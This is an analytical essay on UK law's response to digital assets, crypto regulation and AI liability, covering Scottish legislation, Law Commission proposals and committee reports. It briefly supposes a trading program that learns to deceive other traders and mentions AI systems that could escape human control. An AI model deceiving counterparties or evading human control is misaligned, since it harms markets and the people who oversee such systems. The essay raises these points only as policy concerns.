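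The last row shows most clearly what a legislature can add. When a thief sells a stolen token to someone who pays for it in good faith, one of two innocent people must bear the loss. The owner of a stolen bicycle can normally reclaim it from the buyer, but money has to circulate freely, so the law protects an honest person who accepts a stolen banknote in payment. The Scottish Parliament gave good-faith buyers of tokens the same protection, after a consultation in which most respondents supported the rule. An English judge will have to decide whether to do the same in a dispute between two particular people.

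The Scottish Government's *Digital assets in Scots private law* reports that 18 of 21 consultation respondents thought primary legislation the most effective remedy. Ten of the 21 responses came from the legal sector, so this is better evidence of what lawyers wanted than of public opinion. The Scottish Parliament passed the Bill on 5 March 2026, and it received Royal Assent on 16 April. The definition of a digital asset, on which the other main provisions depend, came into force on 1 July 2026.

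The Act leaves some questions to judges. It requires the electronic system to keep an "immutable" record of transactions but does not specify how strictly to read that word. Hodge noted in 2019 that people can, with difficulty, undo a blockchain transaction by going back to an earlier point and rebuilding the chain from there. A literal reading might therefore exclude the tokens the definition was written to cover, so a court would be unlikely to adopt it. The Act also does not cover insolvency law, because much of it is reserved to the UK Parliament.

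### Rules for crypto firms

Regulation has come from government and regulators, as both Hodge and Vos expected. Cryptoasset firms have had to register with the FCA under money-laundering rules since January 2020, and the FCA's rules on financial advertising have covered cryptoassets since October 2023. In December 2025 the Treasury laid regulations before Parliament for a fuller regime, due to start in October 2027. Firms will then need FCA authorisation to run trading platforms, hold tokens for customers or issue stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency. Judges could not have set up such a licensing scheme, so this part of the law fully supports Hodge's view. But regulation has come slowly, and for now customers may own their tokens in law but have much less regulatory protection than bank depositors.

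### Whose law applies?

Even a perfect British statute would not settle which country's law governs a token. Identical copies of a distributed ledger are stored on computers around the world, and the buyer, the seller and the exchange may all be in different countries. Private international law determines which courts hear such a dispute, which law they apply and where the winner can enforce the judgment. Courts usually look for the place most closely connected with the property, but a bitcoin has no obvious location.

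In Edinburgh, Hodge suggested two ways to get common rules. Countries could agree on a model law, which each legislature may adopt and adapt, like those of the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), or sign a convention, which binds the states that join it. At the very least, he said, they should agree which law governs contracts and property on a cross-border ledger. The United States, the European Union and Britain were already treating cryptoassets in conflicting ways.

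He wondered whether UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that works on harmonising private law, might take this on. Developing countries might suspect that large, rich economies were dictating the rules, and he thought an intergovernmental body could reduce that suspicion. He also mentioned a simpler alternative, a consensus between the leading trading nations, but this would not reduce the suspicion. In later lectures he combined the two ideas, so that countries with big financial sectors would promote the rules and UNIDROIT or the Hague Conference, which specialises in private international law, would issue them. He looked to the Standing International Forum of Commercial Courts for agreement on jurisdiction and enforcement. The Forum was already working on how to enforce money judgments abroad.

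UNIDROIT completed its Principles on Digital Assets and Private Law in 2023. They are guidance for legislatures, not a treaty, so no state has to follow them. They have had some influence in Scotland, where the Scottish Government cited them in support of a definition that does not depend on any particular technology. A model law has also worked for a related problem. Vos (2025) explained in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* that the UK's Electronic Trade Documents Act 2023 is based on an UNCITRAL model law. The Act gives electronic versions of documents such as bills of lading, which shippers use to transfer rights to goods at sea, the same effect as paper ones. The UK was the first G7 country to pass such a law, and France followed in 2024.

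There has been less progress on which law applies, the question Hodge considered the minimum. The Law Commission consulted on it in June 2025. As Vos described the proposals, courts should accept that for some assets no country's law has a better claim to apply than any other's, and should instead aim for a just result that takes account of the parties' legitimate expectations. The Commission also proposed a new court order to help victims of crypto fraud obtain information when they could not reasonably sue anywhere else. Hodge wanted rules agreed between countries. These imaginative proposals would instead give English judges wide discretion, so a bank could not easily predict the outcome.

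Scotland has put off the question of private international law. The University of Aberdeen's *Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill*, a submission by legal academics, advised leaving this to a later stage of reform. It also found a flaw in the government's case for the Bill. Ministers feared that legal uncertainty would discourage technology firms from choosing Scots law for their digital assets, but existing Scottish rules do not let people choose the law that governs property questions.

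The newest body is the International Jurisdiction Taskforce, which Vos set up in July 2025 and chairs. Its members include the Chief Justice of Singapore and the general counsel of the Bank of England and the European Central Bank. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) reported that the taskforce's first position paper, published in February 2026, compared how the UK, the US, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore and Australia treat digital assets. The taskforce is now working on control of tokens, the protection of honest buyers, tokens that represent other assets, and what happens to customers' holdings when a firm fails.

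LawtechUK, the government-backed programme behind the taskforce, describes it as "more agile and pragmatic than larger international law-making bodies". That may well be true, since a panel of experts need not wait for governments to agree. But the taskforce has no power to make law, and its seven jurisdictions are all rich and were chosen because international businesses already use their law. It is much closer to Hodge's fallback, a consensus between leading trading nations, than to the intergovernmental body he hoped would reassure everyone else.

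## Has the UK legislated for AI, as he asked?

It mostly has not. By December 2026 Parliament had passed no general law on AI, more than two years after the government promised a bill on the most powerful models. Parliament had legislated for self-driving vehicles, and Hodge used that law as his model in 2019 when he asked who should pay if a financial firm's machine causes a loss.

### Who pays when a machine causes harm?

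Banks that let their computers deal with each other can agree by contract who bears the losses. An investor who loses money because a stranger's trading program malfunctioned has no such contract, and Hodge thought the law would have to settle who owes compensation. Legislators could make the machine's producer liable, as the law does for a defective kettle, or the firm that owns or operates it. They would also have to choose between strict liability, under which the defendant pays however careful it was, and liability only for harm that a person could reasonably have foreseen.

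Every combination has a drawback. A producer can test its software before selling it but cannot control what a bank does with it. The bank chose to use the software and profits from it, but may be unable to inspect how it works. A foreseeability test is easier on innovators, but the more a system learns for itself, the fewer of its mistakes anyone will have foreseen, and victims would bear the losses from the unforeseen ones. In 2023 Hodge also asked whether it is fair to hold people liable at all if AI systems write their own algorithms. He left these questions open because he regarded them as policy choices for a legislature.

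The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets liability rules for one kind of machine, the self-driving car. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim for injury or damage to property. The victim need not prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was to blame, such as the manufacturer. If the car has no insurance, the owner pays. An insurer may refuse an owner's own claim if the owner made forbidden changes to the software or skipped an update that was obviously critical to safety. The main advantage of this scheme is that the victim is paid before two companies begin the long technical argument about what went wrong.

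Hodge saw scope for compulsory insurance in fintech too, but he doubted that it could cover losses on the scale of financial markets. Drivers in Britain must insure against damage to other people's property, but only up to £1.2 million. A single computer system failure can cost far more. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, cites an estimate that the 2025 hack of the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion, over 1,500 times the motor minimum. Although this was an attack rather than a malfunction, an insurer would worry about both. Hodge also wondered how many insurers would offer cover before the products were standardised and certified, so his scheme would probably need a regulator first.

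Hodge rejected a public compensation fund for fintech like New Zealand's scheme for accident victims, which pays them from levies and taxes regardless of fault. He called the idea "a non-starter" because financial losses could be much larger than payments for personal injury.

Another option was to make the machine a legal person, able to own property and owe damages. Hodge saw no objection in principle. The law has treated one-person companies as separate persons since 1897, and an English court once recognised the legal personality, under Indian law, of a ruined temple that was "little more than a pile of stones". A registered machine could own what it invented, and either the machine or its owner would have to carry insurance. Hodge raised this as a possibility in 2019 and again in 2023 but never recommended it. Legal personality would not remove his doubt about insurance, because someone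 suing a machine with no money of its own could recover no more than the limit of its policy. English law has not adopted this idea. The UKJT started its recent work on AI from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*.

### Testing products, and testing the law

Liability rules mostly apply after someone has suffered a loss. Hodge also wanted regulators to prevent losses, and he doubted "whether there is a public appetite for self-regulation" in finance and technology. He thought statements of ethical standards had a role, but that investors, consumers, and the integrity and stability of the markets needed protection.

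The FCA invented the regulatory sandbox in 2015. A sandbox is a small-scale trial in which a firm has a limited exemption from the normal rules and money available to compensate customers who lose out, and the FCA helps it design safeguards. Hodge suggested using sandboxes to test the law as well. Regulators could apply draft rules on contract, tort and property to the transactions in a trial and see how well they worked before Parliament enacted them. That would give legislators evidence that a court deciding a single dispute does not have. But a small trial would miss dangers that arise only when many firms use similar programs, such as Hodge's worry that traders' programs would all sell at once.

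He also worried that firms would set up wherever the rules were weakest, a practice called regulatory arbitrage. In August 2018 the FCA and eleven other regulators announced the Global Financial Innovation Network, a scheme to let firms test products in several countries at once. Hodge hoped that common standards would gradually give firms less reason to choose a country for its weak rules.

Lord Sales, another Supreme Court judge, reached a similar view about prevention. In a 2019 lecture on algorithms and the law, he proposed an expert public body to scrutinise algorithms in the public interest. Unlike a court, this body could examine a program before the program had harmed anyone.

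### Existing regulators, no new powers

The government set out what it called a "pro-innovation" approach in 2023. It asked existing regulators to apply general principles, including "transparency and explainability" and "contestability and redress", to AI in their own fields, but gave them no new statutory powers. Hodge thought such initiatives promising, but said it would still be "vital to address the wider legal questions" about contract, liability and property.

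There is a good case for leaving AI to existing regulators. A program that reads X-rays and a program that scores loan applicants can do different kinds of damage, and the regulators of hospitals and banks understand those risks better than a new AI office would. They can also revise their guidance faster than Parliament can amend a statute. This is close to what Hodge admired about the sandbox.

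The weakness is that regulators can use only the powers they have. Computer Weekly reported that Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, cannot approve or refuse an AI product before its release. They can act only on how people use it. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, compared AI with the drug industry, which also does great good and can do great damage, and said nobody would consider going without a medicines regulator.

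### The promised AI bill

In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek to legislate for developers of "the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, noted that no bill had followed by the time the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights published their report on AI on 14 September 2026.

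After taking evidence for about a year, the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the law as "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It particularly criticised large developers' freedom to pass liability on to the businesses and public bodies that deploy their systems. These deployers are often less powerful and less able to spot a fault. Hodge had asked whether producers or operators should pay. The committee said responsibility for preventing harm should fall on whoever is best able to prevent it.

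It called for an AI bill and a single independent regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) lists the main recommendations:

- The bill would sort AI systems by risk and place heavier duties on the riskier ones.
- High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or use them.
- Everyone in the supply chain, from designer to user, would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights.
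- Organisations would have to tell people when AI plays a part in decisions with significant effects on them.
- The regulator would set codes of practice, monitor harms and punish breaches.
- Parliament would ban some uses outright, such as subliminal techniques, after a public consultation.

According to Rijo, the committee's ban would also cover the development of very powerful systems, including artificial superintelligence, that risk "widespread and very serious harm" or could escape human control. The committee left this out of its press notice.

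Rijo also reports that the committee wants the statute to contain broad principles, with the detail in codes that are easier to update. This partly answers the objection that any AI statute will soon be out of date. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said that no country yet has an approach to AI that is "fit for purpose", although his committee treats the EU's AI Act as a useful starting point for some of the new duties.

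The government had two months to respond. Its reply was due by 14 November, according to Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), and the campaign group was still waiting when it posted the letter on 1 December.

By then a second committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, had published *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). The MPs found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, depends on AI companies' voluntary cooperation. The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model or stop its release, and inadequate ways for people to get compensation.

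### Why ministers are waiting

The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that the matter was urgent. On 30 November he told senior MPs about a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, which warned that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". Byrne published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Burnham's answer was for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

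Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would seek common standards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before introducing its own AI law. On 7 December, Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) reported that Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had since told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models.

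Reynolds has a point about frontier models. Companies based in the United States and China develop most of them, and a company that disliked a British licensing scheme could stop selling in Britain. His argument is much weaker for liability. Britain already makes importers pay for injuries from defective goods made abroad, and it can decide without the G20's agreement whether a British bank is bound by a deal its computer made. Hodge asked for international agreement as well as domestic legislation.

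Ministers have not always been so cautious. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. It is hard for a government that thinks it can inspect foreign companies to argue that national law is useless. One explanation for the inconsistency is that ministers disagree among themselves. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to settle how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

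Even the bills that the two committees want would leave out much of what Hodge asked for. The human rights committee was concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress, and the business committee mainly with dangerous models. Neither committee's main recommendations deal with contracts that machines devise between themselves, which he thought would require the greatest change in contract law.

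### Software as a product

The Law Commission has done the most concrete work on liability. In a 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, it said that the existing rules on defective products could leave "liability gaps", as Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* reports. A liability gap arises when AI harms someone but no person or company is legally responsible. On 8 October 2026, the Commission opened a consultation on reform.

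The rules are in the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes strict liability, so a consumer injured by a defective product need not prove that the maker was careless. But the Act was written with physical goods in mind. One of the first questions in the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) was whether "product" should include software even when it does not come on a physical object. The table compares the present law with the provisional proposals in the Law Commission's *Product liability*.

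| Question | Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Law Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Doubtful if the customer downloads it | Yes, including AI systems |
| Who can be liable? | Mainly producers, own-brand sellers and importers | Also online marketplaces, fulfilment firms and UK representatives of foreign makers |
| Who proves the defect? | The consumer | The consumer, but a court could sometimes presume one |
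| What losses count? | Injury and damage to private property | Also lost or corrupted data, and property used partly for work |
| When does liability end? | Ten years after supply | The period restarts if the producer substantially modifies the product, and lasts 25 years for hidden harm |

The presumption of defect could matter most for AI. Suppose a home medical device uses a learning system to calculate doses and gives a patient too much. To win under the 1987 Act, the patient must show that the device was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that this caused the injury. The evidence may lie inside a model that the patient cannot examine. With a presumption in the patient's favour, the company, which has the engineers and the records, would have to show that its device was sound. The presumption is rebuttable, so the company would still win if it proved this. The Commission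 links these changes to cases of exceptional difficulty over evidence, and lawyers will no doubt argue about which cases qualify.

The proposals therefore adopt what Hodge called "a product liability model", in which the producer is strictly liable. In his 2023 lecture, he noted that the EU was considering a related change, a proposed directive under which courts would sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The European Commission later dropped that directive, but the EU's new product liability law covers software and eases the burden of proof in some cases.

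The proposals do little for fintech. They cover injury, property and data, but the main ones do not cover purely financial loss, so an investor ruined by a rogue trading program would still have to rely on judge-made law. The government may eventually go a little further. In its October 2026 budget, it promised a 2027 consultation on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which Martin calls the first such commitment by a British government.

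The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Law Commission expects to publish its final report late that year. Its report on digital assets took two and a half years to become an Act, even though the Act is only one sentence long. At the same pace, Parliament would pass a new law on product liability in 2030.

### What courts can do meanwhile

The UKJT, whose 2019 statement helped judges to accept bitcoin as property, is much more optimistic than Hodge was about judge-made law. After a consultation that ended in February 2026, it published a statement on unintended harm caused by AI. It considers the common law flexible enough to deal with such harm and expects judges to adapt existing rules step by step and by analogy, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

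Much of this is convincing. If a solicitor sends a court a list of cases that a chatbot has invented, the judge can ask whether a competent solicitor would have checked them, which is the ordinary test for professional negligence. HSF Kramer notes that the UKJT's draft also considered whether a professional could be liable for *failing* to use AI, and the same test could deal with that as good practice changes. According to SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms*, the draft relied on defamation and negligent misstatement (the law on careless information that causes financial loss) for chatbots that produce false statements. A judge can apply all of these rules now, to facts that have occurred, without waiting for Parliament to define AI.

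But the statement covers only unintended harm. Hodge was most doubtful about fraud and conspiracy, which require knowledge or intention that nobody might have had if a trading program learned to deceive other traders. The UKJT also cannot change the definition of a product, which is set by statute in the 1987 Act.

The common law also can develop only through cases, and there have been very few about AI. IPPR's *Empowering people to hold tech accountable* argues that British civil procedure obstructs claims against technology companies. Some people will never sue because, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found, they do not know that AI played any part in what happened to them. Others will have lost too little to justify the cost of a trial, even if thousands of people have suffered the same loss.

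A statute can impose duties before anyone brings a claim. It can require a company to test a system before release, buy insurance or explain a decision, and it can fund a regulator to check. It can also limit what companies may do by contract. Without such limits, if a small firm has accepted terms that make it bear the cost of mistakes by a developer's software, a judge may have little choice but to enforce them.
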